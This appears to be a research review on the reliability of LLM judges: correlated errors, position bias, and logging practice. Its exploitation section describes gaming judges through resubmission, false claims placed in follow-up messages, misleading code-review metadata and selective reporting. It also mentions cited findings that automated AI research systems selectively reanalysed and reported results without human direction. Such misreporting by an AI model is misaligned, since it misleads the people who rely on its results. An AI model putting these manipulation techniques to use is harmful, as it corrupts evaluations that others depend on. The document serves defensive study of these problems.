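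The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of sentence pairs the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison favors the best judge, because identifying it requires the correct answers. The panel still scored about 4.5 points above the nine judges' average, so voting would help someone who doesn't know which judge to trust.

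Unanimous agreement was also less conclusive than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous pairs, where the models shared a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. Ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the panel was worth only 1.99 independent votes on 1,000 comparisons of chatbot answers with fixed correct labels. The vote share still helped predict accuracy, which on the sentence pairs was 90.9% when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when they weren't.

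Two established methods of combining the votes, both more elaborate than a simple majority, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent ideal. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the votes and that no weighting can solve it, but the tests don't rule out a better method. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting can be worse than the best possible rule when judges' errors depend on one another. Kohli also tested one method that used the correlations, which closed 20.6% of the gap on the chatbot comparisons but did worse than a simple majority on one set of sentence pairs.

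Other studies find the same pattern of shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language-model judges assessed 84 items on which a different kind of model had been confidently wrong. They repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3%. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority of five judges did no better than the best one. It also describes earlier work in which, when twelve judges all preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The other 39.4% are not necessarily errors, since the comparison is with one person's taste. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a proof by Estornell and Liu that strongly correlated errors can make a majority systematically choose the wrong answer.

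Repeated calls to one model are usually even less independent than calls to different models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations between errors in repeated calls of 0.944 to 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax's models. By the formula above, five calls with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of 419 difficult comparisons with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five, a difference of about eight comparisons.

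The formula also applies to repeated calls within one context. In the example with contexts A and B, the correlation between two calls that share a randomly chosen context is the between-context share of the variance, 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Eleven calls in that context therefore give as much information as about 2.3 calls in separate, independently chosen contexts.

Averaging repeated calls can also make a judge's improvement look larger than it is. Fox and colleagues compared one call with an average of eight and checked how often the judge scored a note with an omission lower than the complete version. For their best design, the rate rose from 27% to 43%. But an average of eight scores can take many more values than a single score, so ties fell from 63% to 41%. When each tie counted as half a success, the rate rose only from 58.5% to 63.4%.

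### An average that hides position bias

Many evaluators ask a judge to compare two options in both orders and then average the results, so that a preference for the first or second position cancels out. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this can make a biased model look neutral. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with options labelled A and B and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels swapped in half of the trials.

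On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with the options in one order and all 20 with the order reversed, so it chose each option exactly half the time. A model with no preference between the options would have the same average but behave quite differently. Splitting the variation into noise and context distinguishes the two cases.

| Model | Chooses option X in order 1 | Chooses option X in order 2 | Average | Variance within orders | Variance between orders |
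|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "B" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

Even the total variance is the same for a model that ignores the options and one that finds them equally good. You can tell them apart only by looking at the results for each order.

Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if a model's most common answer letter is the same in both orders of the options. They also scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it preferred one option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and scored 0.06, which would normally suggest it had almost no preferences. When they used a different connection to the model and enabled reasoning, the share of locked dilemmas fell to 22% and the score rose to 0.63. For Opus, a similar change reduced the locked share from 61% to 22% and raised the score from 0.34 to 0.64.

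Across the nine models, the locked share and the preference score correlated at −0.986. As Won and colleagues point out, the definitions nearly guarantee this, because a locked dilemma contributes almost nothing to the score. The changes within one model are better evidence. A model with no preference would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so the 50% they found for Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't establish a position bias. They recommend reporting the locked share next to the average and comparing it with this chance level.

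The dilemmas had no correct answers, but averaging would have the same effect on a judge that compares two chatbot responses. If the judge always picks the second response, averaging over both orders gives a tie, and the two systems appear equally good.

### An earlier case: scoring summaries by sentence

Researchers faced similar choices with older language models. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (*SUMMAC*, 2021) wanted to detect summaries with claims the source document doesn't support. They used models trained to estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. In their example, a model that read the whole document and the whole summary gave a probability of 0.91 that the summary was supported, although its third sentence was not. They therefore compared every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary.

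| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Taking the maximum in each column makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough. The simpler of their two methods then averages the maximums, which gives 0.67 here. The problem is visible in the average for a three-sentence summary, but would be harder to see in the average for a longer one. If nine sentences scored 0.985 and one scored 0.04, the average would be 0.89, almost as high as the misleading score for the whole text, while the minimum would still be 0.04.

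In principle, the minimum is the right choice, since one unsupported sentence makes a summary inaccurate. But it works like an any-flag rule, so one mistaken low score marks an accurate summary as inaccurate. On six data sets, where guessing would score 50%, averaging the maximums scored 72.1% and taking their minimum scored 68.8%. However, *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) lists results for another system that scored 73.3% with the average and 73.5% with the minimum.

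Laban and colleagues' other method keeps more of the evidence. For each summary sentence, it counts how many document sentences fall into each range of scores, and a small trained component turns those counts into a single score. This raised the result from 72.1% to 74.4%.

The case for splitting the document was weaker than it first appeared. With one of the models that Laban and colleagues tested, comparing the texts sentence by sentence raised the simpler method's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With their best model, the sentence-by-sentence method scored 72.1%, the same as comparing the two texts whole. Glover and colleagues also used that model and got their best result, 76.4%, by comparing each summary sentence with the unsplit document, truncated at 500 tokens. Splitting the document as well gave 75.1%. They also found that the original study had tuned the simpler method's thresholds on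 the test data, which tends to inflate scores. Their results support judging each claim in the summary separately, but not necessarily each piece of the source.

### What to store

An aggregation rule hides disagreement permanently only if the software discards the individual verdicts. The vote share is the easiest thing to keep, and it distinguishes a unanimous flag from a narrow one, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. Suppose a judge flagged an item in 12 of 20 calls. It may have had the same near-even chance of flagging the item in every call, or it may have flagged the item in 9 of 10 calls in context A and 3 of 10 in context B. The record can't distinguish these cases unless it includes a context identifier for each verdict.

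A useful identifier must let someone reconstruct the window. For a chunk, that means its start and end positions in the document; for a batch, the other items and their order; and for a code review, the files the agent opened. The record also needs the prompt and the model version. Kishore also recommends keeping access dates, because providers update their models without notice. Without those dates, a change in the model could look like an effect of context.

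The raw output also matters because the software that extracts verdicts can record one the judge did not give. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their answers for up to three rounds, and some pairs' accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points. But if the software couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded "A", and if it couldn't read a later one, it repeated the previous verdict. They did not save the raw responses or a record of these failures, so they could not tell how much of the change came from the debate. Their list of what to report therefore includes the raw outputs, whether the software could read them, and the verdict from every round.

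Stored records can't reveal an inconsistency if each item was judged only once. To find one, a developer can have the model judge each item in a small random sample four times, twice in each of two contexts that shouldn't affect the judgment. These four calls per item are enough to estimate both the rerun flip rate and the context flip rate.

If the software duplicates 1% of items, making three extra calls for each adds about 3% to the total number of calls. With 1,000 duplicated items, a 10% flip rate, measured by comparing one call from each context, has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The sample has to include items the pipeline cleared as well as those it flagged. Rechecking only flagged items, as in user appeals, can reveal flags that disappear in another context but not cleared items that another context would have flagged.

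## How the inconsistency can be exploited

Someone who wants a particular verdict can exploit an inconsistent judge by asking again, by changing what surrounds the item, or by collecting several results and reporting the most convenient one.

| Route | What the person must control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Whether the item gets another verdict | Mostly calculation, with some experiments |
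| Changing what surrounds the item | Part of the other text in the context window | Experiments |
| Choosing which result to report | Several results, and the decision about which to publish | Calculation, experiments and an analysis of real leaderboards |

None of the studies discussed here documents anyone profiting from a language model's inconsistent verdicts in a deployed system. The experiments measure what is possible, but not how often people exploit the inconsistency.

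### Asking again

Suppose a judge should reject an item but accepts it 14% of the time, and the submitter can try again after each rejection. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in five tries is

1 − (1 − 0.14)⁵ = 53%

With 16 tries, it is 91%. The submitter doesn't need to know anything about the judge, because one acceptance is enough.

This calculation fails if the verdict is fixed within a context. For example, the judge might always accept the item in 14% of contexts and always reject it in the rest. Five tries in one context then get the same verdict, so the chance of success stays at 14%. If each try uses a new, randomly drawn context, the chance is 53% again. Most real judges probably fall somewhere between giving a fixed verdict within a context and giving an independent one on each try.

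| Why the judge accepts 14% of the time on average | Five tries in one context | Five tries, each in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 14% in every context | 53% | 53% |
| The chance is 50% in a fifth of contexts and 5% in the rest | 37% | 53% |
| The judge always accepts in 14% of contexts and never in the rest | 14% | 53% |

In terms of the variance split, changing the context helps a submitter most when the differences between contexts are large.

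The 53% is also too high as an average because items differ. If a judge accepts one item 28% of the time and another never, the average is 14%, but five tries succeed 81% of the time for the first item and never for the second, or 40% overall. The tasks behind Yagubyan's average of about 14% also varied, with about a third never producing a flip. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.95 between errors in repeated calls to Qwen3 models. If wrongful acceptances were as strongly correlated, five tries would succeed only about 15% of the time under a standard beta-binomial model.

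In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that approve or deny routine requests such as insurance claims. They used 130 invented requests that clearly fail the written criteria, because a sheet of verified facts lists one required item as missing. When the customer answered a denial with only a polite request to reconsider, the models approved at most 1.9% of requests. The model could see its own denial, so these were not independent tries.

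The study also offers some evidence on how much repeating a request in a new conversation raises the chance of approval. Each model setting judged 129 of the requests twice, in separate conversations. If the lowest totals that Yao and colleagues report both belong to the most lenient setting, that setting approved the request in 14% of its 258 conversations and approved 18% of the requests at least once. If the two verdicts on each request had been independent, it would have approved 25% of the requests at least once.

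A second try can also succeed with human judges. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites an experiment in which two committees of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS judged the same papers. A paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other.

Hatzel and colleagues had a model review 984 papers and revise them based on its reviews, for ten rounds. In some scenarios, this raised the overall score for 36% of the papers. Better writing, cosmetic edits and noise could all have contributed, and one version of the test let the model fabricate results. The same model and prompt produced both the advice and the final score, so the test represents an author who knows exactly which model and prompt will be used to score the paper.

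### Changing what surrounds the item

A model that ignores a plain request to reconsider may still be swayed by where an assertion appears. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a customer filed an insurance claim for a broken stand mixer and twelve plates without proof of ownership. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although none was, and the model approved the claim. When the researchers put the identical message in the note on a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied that copy.

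To isolate the effect of position, they placed the same unsupported claim either inside the original request or in a separate message after a scripted reply of "Noted." The separate message led to more approvals in six of seven settings. The table shows approval rates for four of these settings and for GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model they tested less extensively.

| Model | Request to reconsider, no new claim | Claim inside the request | Same claim in a separate message |
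|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without reasoning | 0.5% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning | 0% | 46.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 0.5% | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, with reasoning | 0% | 51.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap reappeared in four of the seven settings when the test was repeated. It remained significant in three when both versions of the claim had the same label. Position was only part of the problem, because several models often accepted the false claim even when it was inside the request.

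A submitter can also add features unrelated to the criteria. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then had a model rewrite the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. About 35% of preferences flipped when the judges compared the answers directly, but only about 9% did when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The rewriting changed the item, so this isn't a pure test of context, and some rewrites may have been real improvements. But in a direct comparison each answer is also context for the other, which may make small differences in style more noticeable.

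Separate scores are steadier partly because they often tie. On answers that Tripathi and colleagues had deliberately matched in quality, the judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring each answer separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Those ties were correct, but a tie discards information when one answer is better. Landesberg (2026) found in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that separate scores tied in 67% of comparisons. When a judge had to pick the better of two answers, separate scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and direct comparison achieved 61%.

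Models that review code often also receive text about it, such as the author's name and the results of earlier checks. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code with reassuring and alarming versions of this text. The gap in vulnerabilities found between the two versions, as a share of the number each model found with a neutral prompt, averaged 33.2% for the way the prompt framed the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

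In a simulated review tool, misleading metadata that combined all three influences reversed 16% to 45% of correct detections by three commercial models and 75% to 97% of those by five open-weight models. These figures include reversals that a plain rerun would have produced. Some of the lost detections were also probably lucky guesses, because the models did no better than chance in the main test. About half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, the same share as in the test as a whole.

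False reassurance seems to do more harm than false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes from a program-analysis tool alongside 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Notes that falsely reported a safety check lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. But they also cite a study by Thornton in which adversarial code comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though it used only 100 samples.

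Someone who submits more than one of the items that a judge scores together may also affect the scores through threshold priming. If material is spread over several windows, each may contain too little evidence for a judge to recognize it.

### Choosing which result to report

Someone who decides what to publish can benefit from noise without influencing the judge. Suppose ten items are equally good and each gets one score with normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the item's true value, or 4.6 points if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The same happens when someone scores one item under ten prompts and reports the best score.

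*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general formula:

average overstatement = (1 − h) × s × k

Here h is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences, s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and k is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For two candidates k is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, and for a hundred it is 2.51. If real differences account for half the variance, s is 1.41 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the winning score among ten candidates is too high by an average of 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54 = 1.09 noise standard deviations. Scoring the winner again and reporting only the new score removes this bias.

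*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on real leaderboards, where the noise comes from which tasks a benchmark happens to include. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, a score the paper estimates was inflated by 0.9 percentage points through selection. Of the 13 increases in the record during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. This can happen without cheating, because sorting models by score favours the lucky ones.

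Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how easily a researcher could reach a chosen conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" for a wrong scientific conclusion that results from how someone set up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. The study worked as follows:

1. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science that already had human labels. One was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing.
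2. They had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.
3. They formulated 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos.
4. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Random labels would have made it wrong about 53% of the time. Someone free to choose among all the models and prompts could find a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination of model and prompt hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Someone limited to the seven best models could still find a false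 difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

The number of combinations explains part of these results. Eighteen models and at least five prompts give at least 90 combinations. If each independently had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, there would be at least one false positive 99% of the time. For seven models, which give at least 35 combinations, the same calculation predicts 83%, more than the 69.7% that Baumann and colleagues found. The combinations' results must therefore be strongly correlated. The study shows that researchers could have chosen combinations that gave false conclusions, but it doesn't show that they did. Some of the "false" differences may also have been real, with too few human labels to establish them.

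A judge's high accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that judges checking answers to questions were right 96.5% of the time on average, but that the choice of model was still the largest source of variation. On one of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, labelling was 96% accurate, but the conclusions were still wrong 16% of the time.

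The closest documented misconduct occurred at Brian Wansink's food research laboratory at Cornell and did not involve language models. Investigators found that the laboratory had often reanalysed data and reported results selectively until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 papers, and Wansink resigned. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts the case and cites studies in which automated AI research systems frequently reanalysed data and reported results selectively in the same way, without human direction.

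### Defences and their costs

A system can store each verdict and reuse it when identical content returns, as Bugbot does when a programmer has already run it on the same diff. In the resubmission example, this reduces the chance of success in five tries from 53% to 14%. But reuse also makes a wrong verdict permanent, whether it passed a bad item or failed a good one. The developer also has to decide what counts as identical. An exact match fails if one comma changes, while a looser match may apply an old verdict to an item whose meaning has changed.

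Limiting resubmissions involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the judge is wrong on 14% of calls for good items and 14% for bad ones, and its errors are independent.

| Tries allowed | Bad items accepted | Good items still rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 53% | 0.005% |

Making five calls for every item and following the majority would reduce both error rates to 2.2%, at five times the cost. Correlated errors would make the improvement smaller.

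Randomizing the context stops submitters from choosing which items appear beside theirs, or in what order. But used alone, it can make resubmitting more effective, because each try draws a new context. If an item always gets the same verdict in the same context, randomization raises the chance of at least one success in five tries from 14% to 53%. Averaging verdicts over several contexts that differ only in irrelevant ways, then storing the result, is safer but requires more model calls. The arguments for reusing verdicts, limiting resubmissions and randomizing contexts rest on this arithmetic, not on tests of deployed systems.

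Warnings in the prompt have had mixed results. Yao and colleagues told the models to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified. Approvals of follow-ups to a denial fell to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families, but Seed still approved 41% with reasoning and 59% without. The instruction also made Haiku reject more valid requests. When the verified facts included the item that had been missing, Haiku's approval rate without reasoning fell from 86.2% to 76.7%. In Shahriar and colleagues' simulated tool, a detailed warning about metadata reduced the share of lost detections from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised it from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

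Liu and Gao had more success when they checked the tool's claims separately. They used an extra call for each claim to compare it with the code, then showed the reviewing model which claims were false. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model improved less, and its gain was not statistically significant.

Selective reporting requires a different defence. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results of every combination. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) proposes a planned set of prompts, models and repeated samples, partly because cheap labelling makes it easy to keep trying prompts until one gives the desired result. These plans require more computation, and a dishonest researcher can still try different combinations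 on an existing model before registering.

Thomas and colleagues close this gap by having researchers commit to using the first suitable model released after registration. They tested 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks where they knew no effect existed. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other.

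Some of those false effects were probably luck. In one task, models judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories for 100 pairs of days, and choosing the second day at least 53% of the time counted as a false effect. A model that guessed would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such results would disappear by chance on the next model. The protocol is useful because it removes lucky results as well as deliberate ones, but researchers have to wait for a new model to use it, and about a quarter of the false effects carried over.

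Sending split verdicts to a person takes staff time. A service that judges 100,000 posts a day and finds a split on 3% of them would need 3,000 human reviews a day. People may also try to trigger the extra review. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) warns that authors might steer a paper towards the borderline to get more reviews, and recommends assigning some of the extra reviews at random. Random reviews can also catch errors that never produce a split because every call makes them.
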